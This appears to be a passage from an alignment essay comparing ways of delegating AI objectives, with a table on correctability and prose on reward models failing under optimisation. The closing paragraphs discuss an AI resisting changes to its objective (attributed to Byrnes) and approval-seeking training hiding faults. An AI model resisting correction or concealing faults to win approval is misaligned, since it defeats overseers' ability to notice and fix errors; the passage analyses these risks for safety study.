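| Assistants help people judge, layer by layer | The division of the task and the judgements people make on the parts | Probably | The parts, but not always the whole | Yes, if someone notices the error | Unknown for tall hierarchies |
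| Measured signals steered by feedback | The choice of signals and the user's satisfaction | Yes | Only consequences that users notice in time | Yes, while the agent lets them | Doubtful for a strong planner |
| Extrapolated volition | The rules for idealising people and combining their wishes | Short to state, but perhaps very long to spell out | Hardly at all | Only if the procedure allows it | Untested |

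Delegation does more than move the problem in several rows of the table, where the new specification is clearly easier to get right than the old one. The backflip comparisons were much easier to supply than a formula, and a formal statement can be much shorter than its proof. In most rows, designers also have to supply less information, because models can get much of it from human writing or from the world.

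Designing an objective that withstands optimisation is much harder. A reward model that needs only a few hundred comparisons may save designers work and still fail once an agent trains against it for long enough. The proof checker is the main exception, but it covers only claims that someone can state formally. An objective that took designers little work is therefore not necessarily safe to maximise.

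Later correction can make up for some of this weakness, because a rough objective may be good enough if people can replace it in time. But they first have to notice that something is wrong, and training a system to win their approval can make faults harder to notice. They also have to remain able to change the objective, and Byrnes expects a strong planner to resist such changes.
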